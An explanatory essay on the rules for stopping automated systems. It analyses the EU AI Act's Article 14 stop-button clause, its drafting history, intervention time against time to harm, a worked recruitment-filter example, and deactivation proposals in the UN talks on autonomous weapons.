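# Stopping an automated system: deactivation rules for autonomous weapons and the stop-button clause of the EU AI Act

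## What it means to stop an automated system

An automated system is a machine or computer program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include lifts, autopilots, share-trading programs, air-defence guns and many systems that use artificial intelligence (AI). People who write safety rules for such systems usually ask for a way to stop them. This is fairly simple for a lathe with a red stop button beside it. It is harder when the system works far from its operator, acts faster than anyone can follow, or would be dangerous to stop, like an autopilot in mid-flight. The European Union has written a stopping rule for civilian AI, and governments have spent more than ten years discussing one for weapons.

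The civilian rule is part of the EU AI Act, a 2024 law. The Act lists certain uses and products as high-risk, including recruitment, and Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee any AI system used in one of them. The provider is the party that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer is the party that uses it in professional work. In the European Commission's example, the provider is a company that develops a program for screening job applications, and the deployer is a bank that uses it. Article 14(4)(e), the stop-button clause, requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets its overseers intervene in its operation or interrupt it so that it halts "in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14* page, as of July 2026). A safe state is a condition in which the stopped system causes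 no unacceptable harm, including harm caused by the stop itself.

The deactivation rule for autonomous weapons is still only a proposal. Once activated, these weapons can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. They don't have to contain AI, so a landmine fits the definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans some of these weapons and restricts the rest. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation" among the restrictions, with self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary. A December 2025 draft from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which states discuss the subject in Geneva, contains a similar measure. In November 2026 the parties to the CCW gave an expert group two years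 to develop an instrument but left open whether it will be legally binding, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The two rules cover different systems. Article 2(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". *Recital 24*, a passage of the Act's preamble on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bases the exclusion on the EU treaties and on the special character of defence policy, which is subject to public international law. Because of the word "exclusively", if a company sells the same image-recognition program to an army and a hospital, the hospital's copy stays under the Act. The scope of the exclusion is less clear in security work, and a commentary on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, notes that national security is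 hard to distinguish from public security in practice. But no reading of Article 2(3) puts a missile battery under the stop-button clause, and a CCW instrument would not govern a bank's recruitment software. The two rules can therefore be compared only in their wording and design.

The ICRC has made such a comparison in the opposite direction. In June 2018 it brought together independent experts on robotics and AI to find out what civilian experience could teach about control over weapons. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the ICRC's report on the results, notes that the industry standards for industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for human supervision, intervention, and deactivation or a fail-safe.

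### Intervening, halting, deactivating, reversing

"Stopping" can mean several acts that a designer has to distinguish, because a control that performs one may be useless for the others. A warship's close-in weapon, for example, is a gun that detects incoming missiles and fires on them at short range. The ICRC notes that users of such weapons can cancel or suspend an attack.

Intervening in a system means changing what it is doing while it runs, without necessarily stopping it. For example, the operator of a ship's gun might cancel the attack on one radar contact while the gun goes on searching for others. Halting a system means bringing it to a stop. If the operator orders the gun to cease fire, its radar and computer stay on, and it could fire again as soon as the order lapses. Deactivating a system means making it unable to act until a person turns it on again, which on the ship might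 mean cutting power to the firing circuit. Reversing means undoing what the system has already done, which the operator cannot do because rounds in the air cannot be recalled.

The same distinctions apply in an office. Suppose a fault makes the bank's screening program reject every applicant over fifty. A recruiter who notices one odd rejection and puts that application back under consideration has intervened. If she pauses the program, she has halted it, though a timer may restart it at midnight. An administrator who withdraws the program's access to the applications has deactivated it. None of these steps helps applicants who have already received a rejection. To reverse those decisions, the bank has to identify the people affected and write to them, and some will have taken other jobs by then.

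Article 14 of the AI Act separates some of these acts. The stop-button clause covers intervening and interrupting, while the point before it, 14(4)(d), covers being able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. Reversing an output may not undo its consequences. For example, a bank employee can quickly change a job applicant's result from "reject" to "accept" in a database, but the applicant still doesn't have the job she would have started in March.

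Deactivation can also differ in whether a person switches the weapon off or it stops working without human action. The simplest example of the second is self-deactivation, in which a necessary part, such as a battery, runs out. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* lists requirements for deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms among the controls on the weapon itself, along with limits on its targets and on how long it operates. It lists supervision and the ability to intervene separately, as matters of how people and machines interact.

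Deactivating a system is the surest way to prevent further harm from it, but often causes the greatest loss, because it ends whatever protection or service the system was providing. Intervening keeps the service going, but the person has to understand what is going wrong well enough to correct it, whereas switching the system off only requires knowing that something is wrong.

### Supervising a system and approving its actions

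People can restrain a system in two ways while it works. They can approve each action before it happens, which military writers call having a human "in the loop". Or they can use supervised operation, with the human "on the loop", where the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

The difference between approving a system's actions and supervising them is clearest when the operator does nothing, perhaps because he has lost the data link, is looking at another screen, or does not understand the one in front of him. A system that needs his approval will not act without it, while a system he only supervises will go ahead unless he intervenes.

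Article 14 contains both arrangements. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, 14(5) forbids the deployer to act on an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with an exception for some police and border uses. Under the stop-button clause, the overseers can interrupt the system, but it may keep acting until they do. In the weapons talks, several governments would resist anything stricter than supervision. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate stated for the record on the last evening of the expert group's work in September 2026 that references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring constant direct human control over a weapon in every phase of its use.

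According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons in service are supervised in real time by a human operator who can intervene. In an earlier paper, the ICRC said that for supervision to work, the operator needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for taking back control or deactivating the system, such as a communication link or a physical switch. It called supervision no panacea even under these conditions, because operators tend to trust the machine's output over their own doubts (automation bias), lose track of what is happening when they only watch, and can feel less responsible for the result when the machine acts as a "moral buffer".

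Approval can fail too, because someone who must confirm several hundred proposals an hour may well end up confirming all of them, and automation bias is as much a danger there as in supervision. Still, the choice between approval and supervision usually depends on speed. A crew that had to approve each burst of fire against an incoming missile might not do so before it arrived, so the navy gives up approval and keeps a veto. But the missile's speed also leaves the operator very little time to use the veto.

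### Intervention time and time to harm

A stop prevents a harm only if it takes effect before the harm does. Two lengths of time decide the matter, and both run from the start of the fault. The time to harm ends with the first serious harm. The intervention time ends when the system has actually stopped, and it has four parts:

time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit the command + time for the system to stop

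The stop is in time if this sum is smaller than the time to harm.

Suppose an operator needs 60 seconds to notice a fault and 20 seconds to decide what to do. The command takes 1 second to reach the system, and the system takes 4 seconds to come to rest. The intervention time is 85 seconds. If the fault first causes serious harm after an hour, the operator has more than 58 minutes to spare. If the harm comes after 10 seconds, the system stops 75 seconds too late, even though the button, cable and brakes all work.

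Making transmission and braking instantaneous would save only 5 of the 85 seconds. An alarm that cuts the time to notice from 60 seconds to 2 would reduce the total to 27 seconds, which is still too slow for the harm that comes after 10. If the operator also had standing orders to stop at once when the alarm sounds, and this cut the decision to 3 seconds, the total would be 10 seconds and the stop would coincide with the harm. To stop the system any sooner, a person would have to notice and decide in less than 5 seconds every time, even at the end of a night shift, so a stop button is the wrong tool for the fast harm, however well it is built.

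Noticing the fault takes the most time in this example, and is probably the least predictable step in real cases. A manufacturer can measure braking distance, but how soon a bored person spots a subtle fault varies with the person and the hour, and a fault that looks like normal operation may go unnoticed for weeks. A long delay before harm is no protection in that case. In the example, the harm that comes after an hour still happens if nobody looks at the screen in that time. A separate point of the AI Act, 14(4)(a), requires that overseers be able to monitor the system with a view to detecting anomalies and unexpected performance. The stop-button clause depends on this monitoring, because an overseer who has not noticed a fault has no reason to press the button.

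Designers can also delay the harm to give people more time to stop the system. If the bank's program holds every rejection letter for a day before sending it, a fault that would have hurt applicants within seconds takes a day to do so, and a recruiter has time to check the letters. The warship's gun can't be delayed this way because the missile it has to shoot down keeps approaching.

A late stop can still prevent further harm. Suppose the fault in the example causes one serious harm every 10 seconds. By the time the system comes to rest, at 85 seconds, it has caused eight, and the operator has prevented the ninth and all later ones. A stop control is therefore worth fitting even where it cannot prevent the first harm, but a rule that counts it as protection against that first harm overstates what it can do.

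### Four questions for any stopping rule

A rule that requires a stop control leaves much undecided unless the rule or a supporting standard settles the following questions. They apply to a gun, a car or a trading program as much as to the high-risk systems covered by the AI Act.

1. How quickly must the stop work? The ICRC asks for "timely" intervention and deactivation, and the word has no meaning until somebody compares the intervention time with the time to harm in the particular use. Four seconds to come to rest may be excellent for a conveyor belt and hopeless for a saw.

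2. What condition must the system be left in? A motionless machine is not always a safe one. A car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway has obeyed the command and put its passengers in danger, and a close-in weapon that goes dead during a missile attack leaves the ship without its last defence.

3. What happens to actions already begun? A missile may be in flight, an order may already be at the stock exchange, a letter may be in the post. The rule can require a way of cancelling such actions, or a way of undoing them afterwards, or it can leave them to run their course. Halting the system that started them settles none of this.

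4. What is required when people are too slow? One possibility is to slow the machine down: *Operationalising human control*, an article on Grounded Curiosity, argues that autonomous weapons may need to work at human speed, so that their decisions do not outrun human intervention. Another is an automatic stop that does not wait for a person. The ICRC regards supervision and the ability to deactivate as "absolute minimum requirements" and argues for limits on the task, the place and the period of operation as well, which make the consequences of a weapon's use more predictable even if nobody manages to stop it. Where none of these measures is enough, the remaining course is not to use the system for that task.

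## The stop-button clause in Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The stop-button clause, part of a single sentence, changed several times between 2019 and 2024. In the final version, the provider's duty to let overseers intervene or bring the system safely to a halt applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Drafters added the requirement for a safe state late in the process. They also removed an earlier phrase about intervening in real time and added no other wording about speed.

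### The drafts from 2019 to 2024

The earliest version of the stop-button clause is a checklist question in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The checklist asked developers whether they had a stop button or a procedure to abort an operation safely where needed. A follow-up question asked whether the procedure would abort the process entirely, abort part of it, or hand control to a human. For example, a bank that uses a program to screen job applications could shut the program down, suspend it for one vacancy, or pass the remaining applications to a recruiter.

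In its White Paper of February 2020, a consultation document that preceded the law, the European Commission listed four forms that human oversight could take:

- A person reviews and validates each output before it takes effect, as with a refusal of social security benefits.
- The output takes effect at once and a person can review it afterwards, as with a refused credit card.
- A person monitors the system while it runs and can "intervene in real time and deactivate" it. The example is a stop button in a driverless car, for use when a human decides that the car is not operating safely.
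- The designer limits what the system may do, for instance by making a driverless car stop in poor visibility, when its sensors may become less reliable.

Of these texts, only the White Paper includes a timing requirement for the stop. "Real time" means that the person acts while the system is acting, so a shutdown that takes effect the next morning would not qualify, but the phrase doesn't set a limit in seconds. The White Paper also uses "deactivate", which is stronger than "interrupt", the word in the final clause.

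In July 2020 the expert group published a revised checklist, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020). It kept the question about a stop button or a procedure to abort an operation safely, but dropped the follow-up about what the procedure would abort. A separate question, under technical robustness, was whether developers had defined "tested failsafe fallback plans" for errors of any origin, and procedures to trigger them. The stop-button clause does not require anyone to test the fallback.

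The European Commission's proposal for the law, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), turned the idea into a duty by requiring that overseers be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through a stop button or a similar procedure. Once adopted, the rule would have legal force and cover every high-risk system, but it omitted "real time", "deactivate" and the earlier requirement that the stop be safe. It also referred to interrupting the system, whereas both checklists had referred to aborting an operation. An operation could include a batch of letters already going out, which may still be in the post when the system is idle.

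The European Parliament (2024) brought safety back in amendments adopted on 14 June 2023, which required the system to halt in a safe state except where human interference would increase the risk. The exception matters if, for example, an inexperienced operator switches off an AI system that is balancing the load on an electricity network during a storm. The stop may black out a city that the system would have kept supplied with power.

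The final text of 2024 kept the requirement that the system halt in a safe state, but dropped Parliament's exception for cases where interference would raise the risk. A provider who thinks that stopping its system would be dangerous must therefore design a safe way to halt it, or argue that a stop control would not be "appropriate and proportionate". That phrase, unlike the exception, provides no test, but it also makes it harder for a provider to leave out the stop control merely by claiming that its customers would use it badly.

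The final text added only an indirect requirement on timing, which is that the stop procedure must allow the system to halt in a safe state. Reaching a safe state may take longer than cutting the power, so the clause leaves room for an orderly shutdown. It sets no limit on how long that may take. The clause omits the White Paper's phrase "real time", but this is weak evidence that the legislators meant to allow slow stops, because the White Paper listed possibilities and was not a draft of the article.

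### The wording of the final clause

The first ambiguity is in the phrase "intervene" or "interrupt", which could mean that a provider may choose which ability to build or that overseers must have both. The requirement that the system enable the overseers supports the second reading, since a shop that enables its customers to pay by cash or card normally accepts both. Overseers would then need both abilities unless one makes no sense for the system in question. Grammatically, the requirement of a safe state applies only to interruption. The clause therefore provides no such safeguard when an overseer intervenes by changing a setting and leaves the system running in a worse condition than before.

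"Similar procedure" allows for systems that nobody can stop with one button, such as a program running on several servers. A shutdown sequence at a control desk probably qualifies. People fit stop buttons because they are quick to use, so the word "similar" implies that the procedure must also be reasonably quick. On that reading, an email to the provider's help desk, answered on the next working day, would not qualify. The word is weak evidence for a speed requirement, though, and nobody could derive a number of seconds from it.

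The system must then "come to a halt". This requires less than deactivation, since the wording doesn't rule out a program that pauses on command and later restarts by itself. A provider could reply, often correctly, that a system about to restart is not in a safe state, but then the restart is ruled out by the words "safe state", as it was by "deactivate" in the White Paper.

The Act does not define "safe state". Engineers use the term for machines, where it usually concerns injury and damage, and a halted recruitment program would be safe in that sense. The structure of Article 14 supports a wider meaning. Paragraph 4, which contains the clause, exists "for the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", and paragraph 2 requires oversight to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Given that purpose, a halt that leaves people suffering unlawful discrimination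 is hard to call safe.

The qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to every measure in paragraph 4, including the stop. In *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, the Polish lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło distinguishes the two adjectives. Proportionality sets how intense the oversight must be, given the risk, the system's autonomy and its context, so a low-risk system might need checking only at intervals. Appropriateness concerns whether the method suits the kind of system. Wojdyło warns against using appropriateness to leave a measure out altogether, and his minimum would be actual human oversight, the ability of a human to halt the system, and the possibility of preventing or reversing its undesirable effects. The text sets no such minimum, but without one a provider could avoid the stop requirement entirely by arguing that its product is awkward to stop.

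### What the neighbouring provisions add

Paragraph 1 is the closest Article 14 comes to a rule about timing. It requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". This rules out a system that people can examine only after it has finished its work. The paragraph doesn't specify whether oversight must cover every action or only the system's general behaviour.

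Wojdyło thinks the stop-button clause may be meant only to let people correct a faulty system for the future, including by halting it, and not to let them prevent the effects of each process it runs. Someone who watches overall trends and never looks at individual cases might then satisfy the clause, even if they stop the system too late for its first victims. He considers ongoing monitoring safer for a provider, and thinks overseeing every process before it takes effect would achieve the clause's aim most fully, but he doesn't find either requirement in the wording.

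Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider of an exam-marking program might build in a pause command and instruct schools to hold the results for two days before release. The two-day hold may give a teacher more useful time than the pause command, even though it involves no button.

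Article 14(4)(d) is the paragraph that most affects actions already taken. It concerns the ability to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Wojdyło argues that if the ability to reverse outputs were a separate requirement, the Act would in effect ban every high-risk system whose outputs cannot be undone, including many in critical infrastructure and medicine. He therefore treats deciding not to use the system and reversing its output as alternatives. On this reading, people may check reversible outputs afterwards, perhaps only when somebody complains, but the overseer must be able to stop an irreversible output from taking effect and so has to look at each case beforehand.

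Wojdyło's example is a system that watches several thousand students during an online exam and can remove those it flags for suspected cheating. A removed student loses the chance to sit the exam, so the overseer must learn of each proposed removal before it happens and have enough time to examine it. This rule is stricter about time than anything he finds in the stop-button clause, although it sets no limit in seconds either. He admits that it may be very difficult to apply to systems that manage critical infrastructure.

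Under Recital 73, in the Act's preamble, systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that they cannot override and be responsive to the human operator. They should also, where appropriate, have a mechanism to guide and inform overseers about whether, when and how to intervene, or to stop the system if it doesn't perform as intended. This mechanism could help overseers notice faults sooner. Recitals help to interpret the articles but do not create duties by themselves.

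Three more articles deal with faults. Article 15 requires resilience against errors and faults, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans, which can stop a system without waiting for a person, as one way to achieve this. Under Article 26(5), a deployer with reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. Article 20 requires a provider with reason to believe that its system breaches the Act to take corrective action immediately, which may mean repairing, withdrawing, disabling or recalling it. This duty starts only when the provider suspects a breach, which may be weeks after the fault, and it gives no direct remedy to people the product has already harmed.

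A stop control also needs somebody to use it. Wojdyło points out that the Act never explicitly requires deployers to keep a high-risk system under human oversight while they use it. Article 26(2) requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but a deployer could read this literally as applying only if it chooses to have oversight. Wojdyło rejects that reading because deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, which have to describe the oversight measures. His conclusion is sensible, since the stop control a provider must fit would protect nobody if the deployer had no one there to use it. He still considers the lack of an explicit requirement an essential defect of the Act.

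### Systems faster than their overseers

None of these provisions states what happens when a system can cause serious harm before any person could stop it, and the text supports two readings. On the strict reading, such a system fails Article 14(1) because people cannot oversee it effectively, so its provider must slow it down or keep it off the market. On the proportional reading, automatic limits can replace human intervention during the seconds when a person would be too slow to intervene.

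The Act's high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in running an electricity supply, such as a hypothetical system that disconnects homes from an overloaded power line. If a fault makes this system cut off 40,000 homes within a second, the stop button cannot prevent those disconnections, because the operator needs 90 seconds to notice the fault, decide and take the system offline. If the provider limits the system to 200 disconnections a minute, the operator can stop it after 300. But in a real overload, the system might need to disconnect 40,000 homes at once to save the line, and the limit would prevent that. Under the strict reading, the unlimited version is unlawful. Under the proportional reading, the limited version is acceptable, and perhaps the unlimited one is too, if another automatic safeguard works well enough.

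The strict reading rests mainly on the order of the paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires effective oversight "by natural persons" and does not mention proportionality. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" appear only in paragraph 4, which implements the first three. It would be odd if a qualification on the means allowed a provider to avoid providing effective human oversight. Paragraph 2 gives oversight a particular role where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, which include fail-safe plans under Article 15. If the provider counts the fail-safe as the oversight, nobody is left to catch the fail-safe's mistakes.

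Wojdyło takes a similar view. He thinks machines may help the overseer but cannot replace the overseer's awareness of what the system is doing. He accepts that at least some systems built to run a huge number of processes in a short time may have to become less efficient so that humans can actually oversee them. He would rather have providers change a system's architecture than have regulators relax the requirement to suit it.

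The first argument for the proportional reading is that paragraph 1 concerns oversight of a system during its use and does not mention a human veto over each action. Paragraph 2 aims to "prevent or minimise" risks, and somebody who limits a fault to 300 homes has minimised it. Paragraph 3 ties oversight to the system's level of autonomy, so the legislators knew that some systems would act alone. But paragraph 3 could also count against the proportional reading, because greater autonomy may be a reason for closer supervision.

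The European Commission's White Paper, which preceded the Act, counted constraints set at the design stage as a form of human oversight, and recital 73 still mentions built-in constraints in its discussion of oversight. A car with such a constraint stops by itself in fog because people decided months earlier that it should. The structure of the Act is a further argument against reading Article 14 as a ban on fast systems. The Act expressly bans certain practices in Article 5 and permits high-risk systems under conditions. Some of the infrastructure on the high-risk list is automated for speed. If the legislators had wanted to prohibit those systems for being fast, they would probably have said so in Article 5 rather than leaving it to the word "effectively".

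The proportional reading is stronger than the strict one for individual actions, but not for the system as a whole. A provider can probably rely on an automatic limit to contain the first wrong disconnection. It cannot plausibly claim that people oversee the system effectively if they cannot notice a continuing fault and stop it before the harm grows serious. Irreversible outputs are the hardest case because Article 14(4)(d), as Wojdyło interprets it, would require a person to see each one first, and no automatic limit makes that possible in a twentieth of a second.

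### A recruitment filter stopped after 4,000 rejections

Recruitment software shows a different weakness. The overseer has days to act and the stop works, but many applicants can be rejected before anyone presses it. The European Commission's White Paper had already proposed that AI used in recruitment should always count as high-risk. Consider again the bank's filter that rejects every applicant over fifty, and suppose the fault begins on a Monday. By Thursday afternoon the filter has rejected 4,000 people. The bank has sent 2,600 rejection letters, another 900 are waiting on its mail server, and 500 rejections exist only in the database. Another 1,200 applications are waiting for the filter. A recruiter notices the pattern and presses stop, and the program halts within a second.

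The filter is now in what an engineer would call a safe state, since it does nothing and can't physically hurt anyone. But the mail server is part of the bank's ordinary software and will send its 900 letters overnight unless somebody stops that too. The 4,000 applicants are still excluded, and the 1,200 who are waiting may miss the interview deadline if their files stay in the halted program.

If "safe" includes fundamental rights, as the link to paragraph 2 suggests, a halt would have to prevent the fault from doing further damage of this kind. The stop command should hold unsent letters, pass the waiting applications to a recruiter, and mark every rejection since Monday as provisional so that nobody relies on it to fill the vacancy. A provider could build most of this fairly easily, but it would have to know about the bank's mail server or instruct the bank to connect the system to it.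 The clause gives little guidance on whether the provider has to do this. A cautious provider would, but one looking for the cheapest compliant product could point out that "safe state" describes the system, not the applicants.

Even under the generous version, 2,600 people have still received a rejection letter. The stop-button clause does not help them, because stopping the system affects only what it does next. Article 14(4)(d) comes closest to helping them. It requires the provider to supply a system that lets overseers reverse its output, or at least decide not to use it, so the recruiter must have had some way to prevent or undo the rejections, but it does not require the bank to undo them. Suspending the filter under Article 26(5) and correcting it under Article 20 protect only future applicants.

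Other rules offer limited help. Deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, which should let the bank find out whom the filter rejected. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of certain adverse decisions based on a high-risk system's output, if they ask for one. Outside the Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made solely by automated means. Where it permits them on the basis of a contract or consent, the applicant can demand human intervention and contest the result. Employment-equality law forbids unjustified age discrimination in hiring and may give rejected applicants a claim. All of these except the logging rule depend largely on the applicant taking action, and an applicant who receives a polite standard letter has little reason to suspect a fault. If one in a hundred complains, the bank hears from 40 people and the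 other 3,960 stay rejected.

This creates a difficulty for Wojdyło's division between reversible and irreversible outputs. He would allow reversible decisions to be checked only afterwards, or even only when someone contests them. On Thursday the bank can easily reverse any of the 4,000 rejections. Three weeks later, when it has filled the post, reversing a rejection no longer gives the applicant a chance at the job. The lighter form of oversight is therefore adequate only if the bank looks for errors while the vacancy is still open, and complaints alone are a poor way to find them.

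### Guidance, standards and dates

National authorities have begun to fill some of these gaps. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, published a guide to Article 14 developed from Spain's regulatory sandbox, a programme where companies and authorities test the Act's requirements together. The guide has no legal force. In it, AESIA interprets the stop-button clause as requiring a mechanism for deactivating the system, an associated procedure, or both. The mechanism must allow the system's "immediate deactivation", however autonomous the system is. The organisation may also have a business continuity plan to recover the process the system supported.

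That restores two ideas from the White Paper, deactivation and speed. But "immediate" describes how quickly the machine responds to the command, and sets no limit on how long a person may take to give it. Immediate deactivation can also conflict with the need for a safe state. One of AESIA's two running examples is a smart insulin pump, and a diabetic patient whose pump stops may soon be in danger. The guide explains how a doctor should validate each dose before the patient receives it, but not what the pump should do when someone deactivates it. The continuity plan is meant to restore the service, which does not in itself keep the patient safe in the meantime.

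AESIA goes further than the clause on decisions already made. If a system acts before people review its decisions, the provider must make it possible to reverse them later. The agency doesn't particularly recommend this arrangement for high-risk uses, because the effects on people's rights may be hard to reverse. It usually recommends that a person validate each action beforehand, even when there are many. A bank that followed this advice would have asked a recruiter to confirm all 4,000 rejections, though it is unclear how soon the recruiter would have noticed the pattern.

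The guide describes a "forced error" mode, available only in test environments, in which the system is made to produce wrong outputs while the deployer watches how its staff respond. The doctor overseeing the insulin pump, for instance, might be shown an unsuitable dose and have to spot and correct it. AESIA proposes the exercise as a remedy for automation bias, not for the stop-button clause, but a deployer could also use it to measure how long people take to notice a fault. As documentation for the clause itself, the guide suggests that the provider have manuals describing the mechanism or procedure for interrupting the system.

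More precise requirements may come from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Their draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and was still in development when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025. Compliance is voluntary, but once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Most providers will therefore probably build whatever stop control the standard describes. If it contains no method for setting a response time or choosing a safe state, they will have little reason to work one out. Article 96 also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include the oversight rules.

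The amending regulation of 2026, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the standards bodies and the Commission more time by postponing the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 marks no amendment to Article 14 itself, so the clause is no clearer than before. Because of the delay, the EU's courts have had no occasion to choose between the strict and the proportional reading.

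### Testing whether people can stop the system

Even when a standard is precise, someone still has to check whether people can do what it describes. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two methods. An auditor can work through a checklist; the paper's sample items include whether there is a stop button that allows the overseer to intervene. Or researchers can run an experiment to record whether overseers monitoring a system for a set period detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and correctly override the system's decisions.

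The checklist takes little effort but, as Langer and colleagues point out, may certify oversight that doesn't work. The bank's filter would pass their sample item because its button halts the program within a second, and it would have passed even on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, when nobody pressed the button. The experiment comes much closer to testing whether oversight works, but it needs people trained in user studies, its results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using an experiment where the checklist gives no clear result.

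The division of labour for the stop-button clause could be fairly simple. Without a psychologist's help, a technician can measure how long a command takes to arrive and how long the system takes to halt, and can inspect the system's final state. The expensive method is needed only to measure how long a person takes to notice a fault and decide to stop the system.

The skills that oversight requires also depend on the type of work. Langer and colleagues expect that overseers of autonomous vehicles may need to stay vigilant for long periods, while those in hiring and credit scoring may need training in ethical reasoning. A single test of "human oversight" would miss one of these needs. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux similarly distinguishes oversight that forms part of a decision from oversight that corrects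 one. When a recruiter must approve each rejection, working slowly delays every decision. When the recruiter can only correct rejections, working slowly lets harm through. Timing is therefore a safety requirement mainly for corrective oversight, the kind the stop-button clause provides.

Langer and colleagues also see a risk for enforcement. Without concrete, testable standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify whatever it did as the best option available at the time. Small firms, by contrast, may lack the staff to work out what the law requires and may decide not to use AI at all. A provider of the bank's filter could defend almost any response time after the event, because nobody had to write one down beforehand. A standard could change that by requiring the provider to state, before sale, how quickly it assumes each serious fault would cause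 harm and how long it has measured real overseers taking to intervene.

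## Deactivation in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

The demand that people be able to switch off an autonomous weapon grew out of an older duty to call off an attack that has become unlawful. Governments disagree about whether that duty already requires them to build weapons that a person can stop. An expert group in Geneva worked on draft wording from 2024 to 2026 but did not resolve the disagreement.

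### The duty to cancel an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or has special protection, as a hospital does. They must also do so if the attack looks likely to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The provision is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), the body of law that restricts how armies fight.

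This duty protects people only if someone learns of the changed facts early enough and can stop the attack. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles until it finds a target, to search a valley for army lorries for two hours. Forty minutes later, a column of refugees drives into the valley, some of them in old army lorries. An observer needs four minutes to recognise them and report, and the commander orders the weapon away a minute after that. If the munition is still ten minutes from the column, it turns back in time. If it is already overhead, it will probably strike while the observer is still identifying the column. If it has no radio link, the commander cannot cancel the attack during the remaining 75 minutes, even though she knows she should.

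She has not clearly broken the law in that last case. An artillery crew can't recall a shell either, and nobody argues that this makes artillery unlawful. On a narrow reading, Article 57(2)(b) obliges attackers to cancel only what they can still cancel. This reading fits the ICRC's 2005 study of customary IHL (the unwritten law that binds states whatever treaties they have joined), which describes the duty as doing "everything feasible" to cancel. But Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians and all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons. A commander who expected refugees on that road and had a munition with a radio link available may have broken the law by launching one without a link.

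That argument is stronger the longer a weapon runs after launch. Little changes on the ground during the perhaps one minute a shell is in the air, but a great deal can change in two hours. The gunner also knows where the shell will land, while the user of an autonomous weapon may not know which object it will strike, or when, so more of the legally relevant facts emerge after launch.

Article 57(2)(b) also doesn't specify to whom the facts must "become apparent". If the only camera pointed at the refugees is the munition's own, and its software classifies them as an army column, no person learns that they are refugees and the duty to cancel may never arise. The requirement of constant care counts against an attacker who deliberately avoids learning the facts, but a deactivation control does little for compliance with Article 57 unless somebody also watches the area.

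Several important military powers, including the United States, Israel and Turkey, have not joined the Protocol. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey told the expert group in September 2026 that it accepted the mandatory wording in the group's text only as a reflection of obligations each state already has, not as settled customary law. These states could therefore deny that they were bound by a rule that derived the ability to deactivate from Article 57 alone.

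### What states and campaigners have asked for

The ICRC's phrase "timely intervention and deactivation" goes back to its May 2021 position, which recommended new binding rules. For the autonomous weapons it would not ban, the ICRC proposed limits on targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use, and requirements to ensure effective human supervision and timely intervention. Supervision matters because it allows someone to notice that an attack has gone wrong.

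Campaigners reached a similar demand through the idea of meaningful human control. The British organisation Article 36, named after the same Protocol's article on the legal review of new weapons, introduced the phrase into the debate. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the organisation, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes (2016) write that such control would include predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, accountability, and timely human action with a potential for timely intervention. The word "potential" allows a weapon to run by itself for a while, provided that a person could step in. How long it may do so depends on the other elements, since a user who can predict where a weapon will go and what it will attack has less need to interrupt it.

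China has instead used deactivation as a test of which weapons to ban. In a 2018 position paper, it listed five basic characteristics of the lethal autonomous weapons that the talks should address. One was the impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the device once it has started. The others were lethality, full autonomy throughout the task, indiscriminate effect, and an ability to evolve beyond human expectations. In a 2022 paper, China used a similar list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Acceptable ones stay under human control, and people can suspend them at any time.

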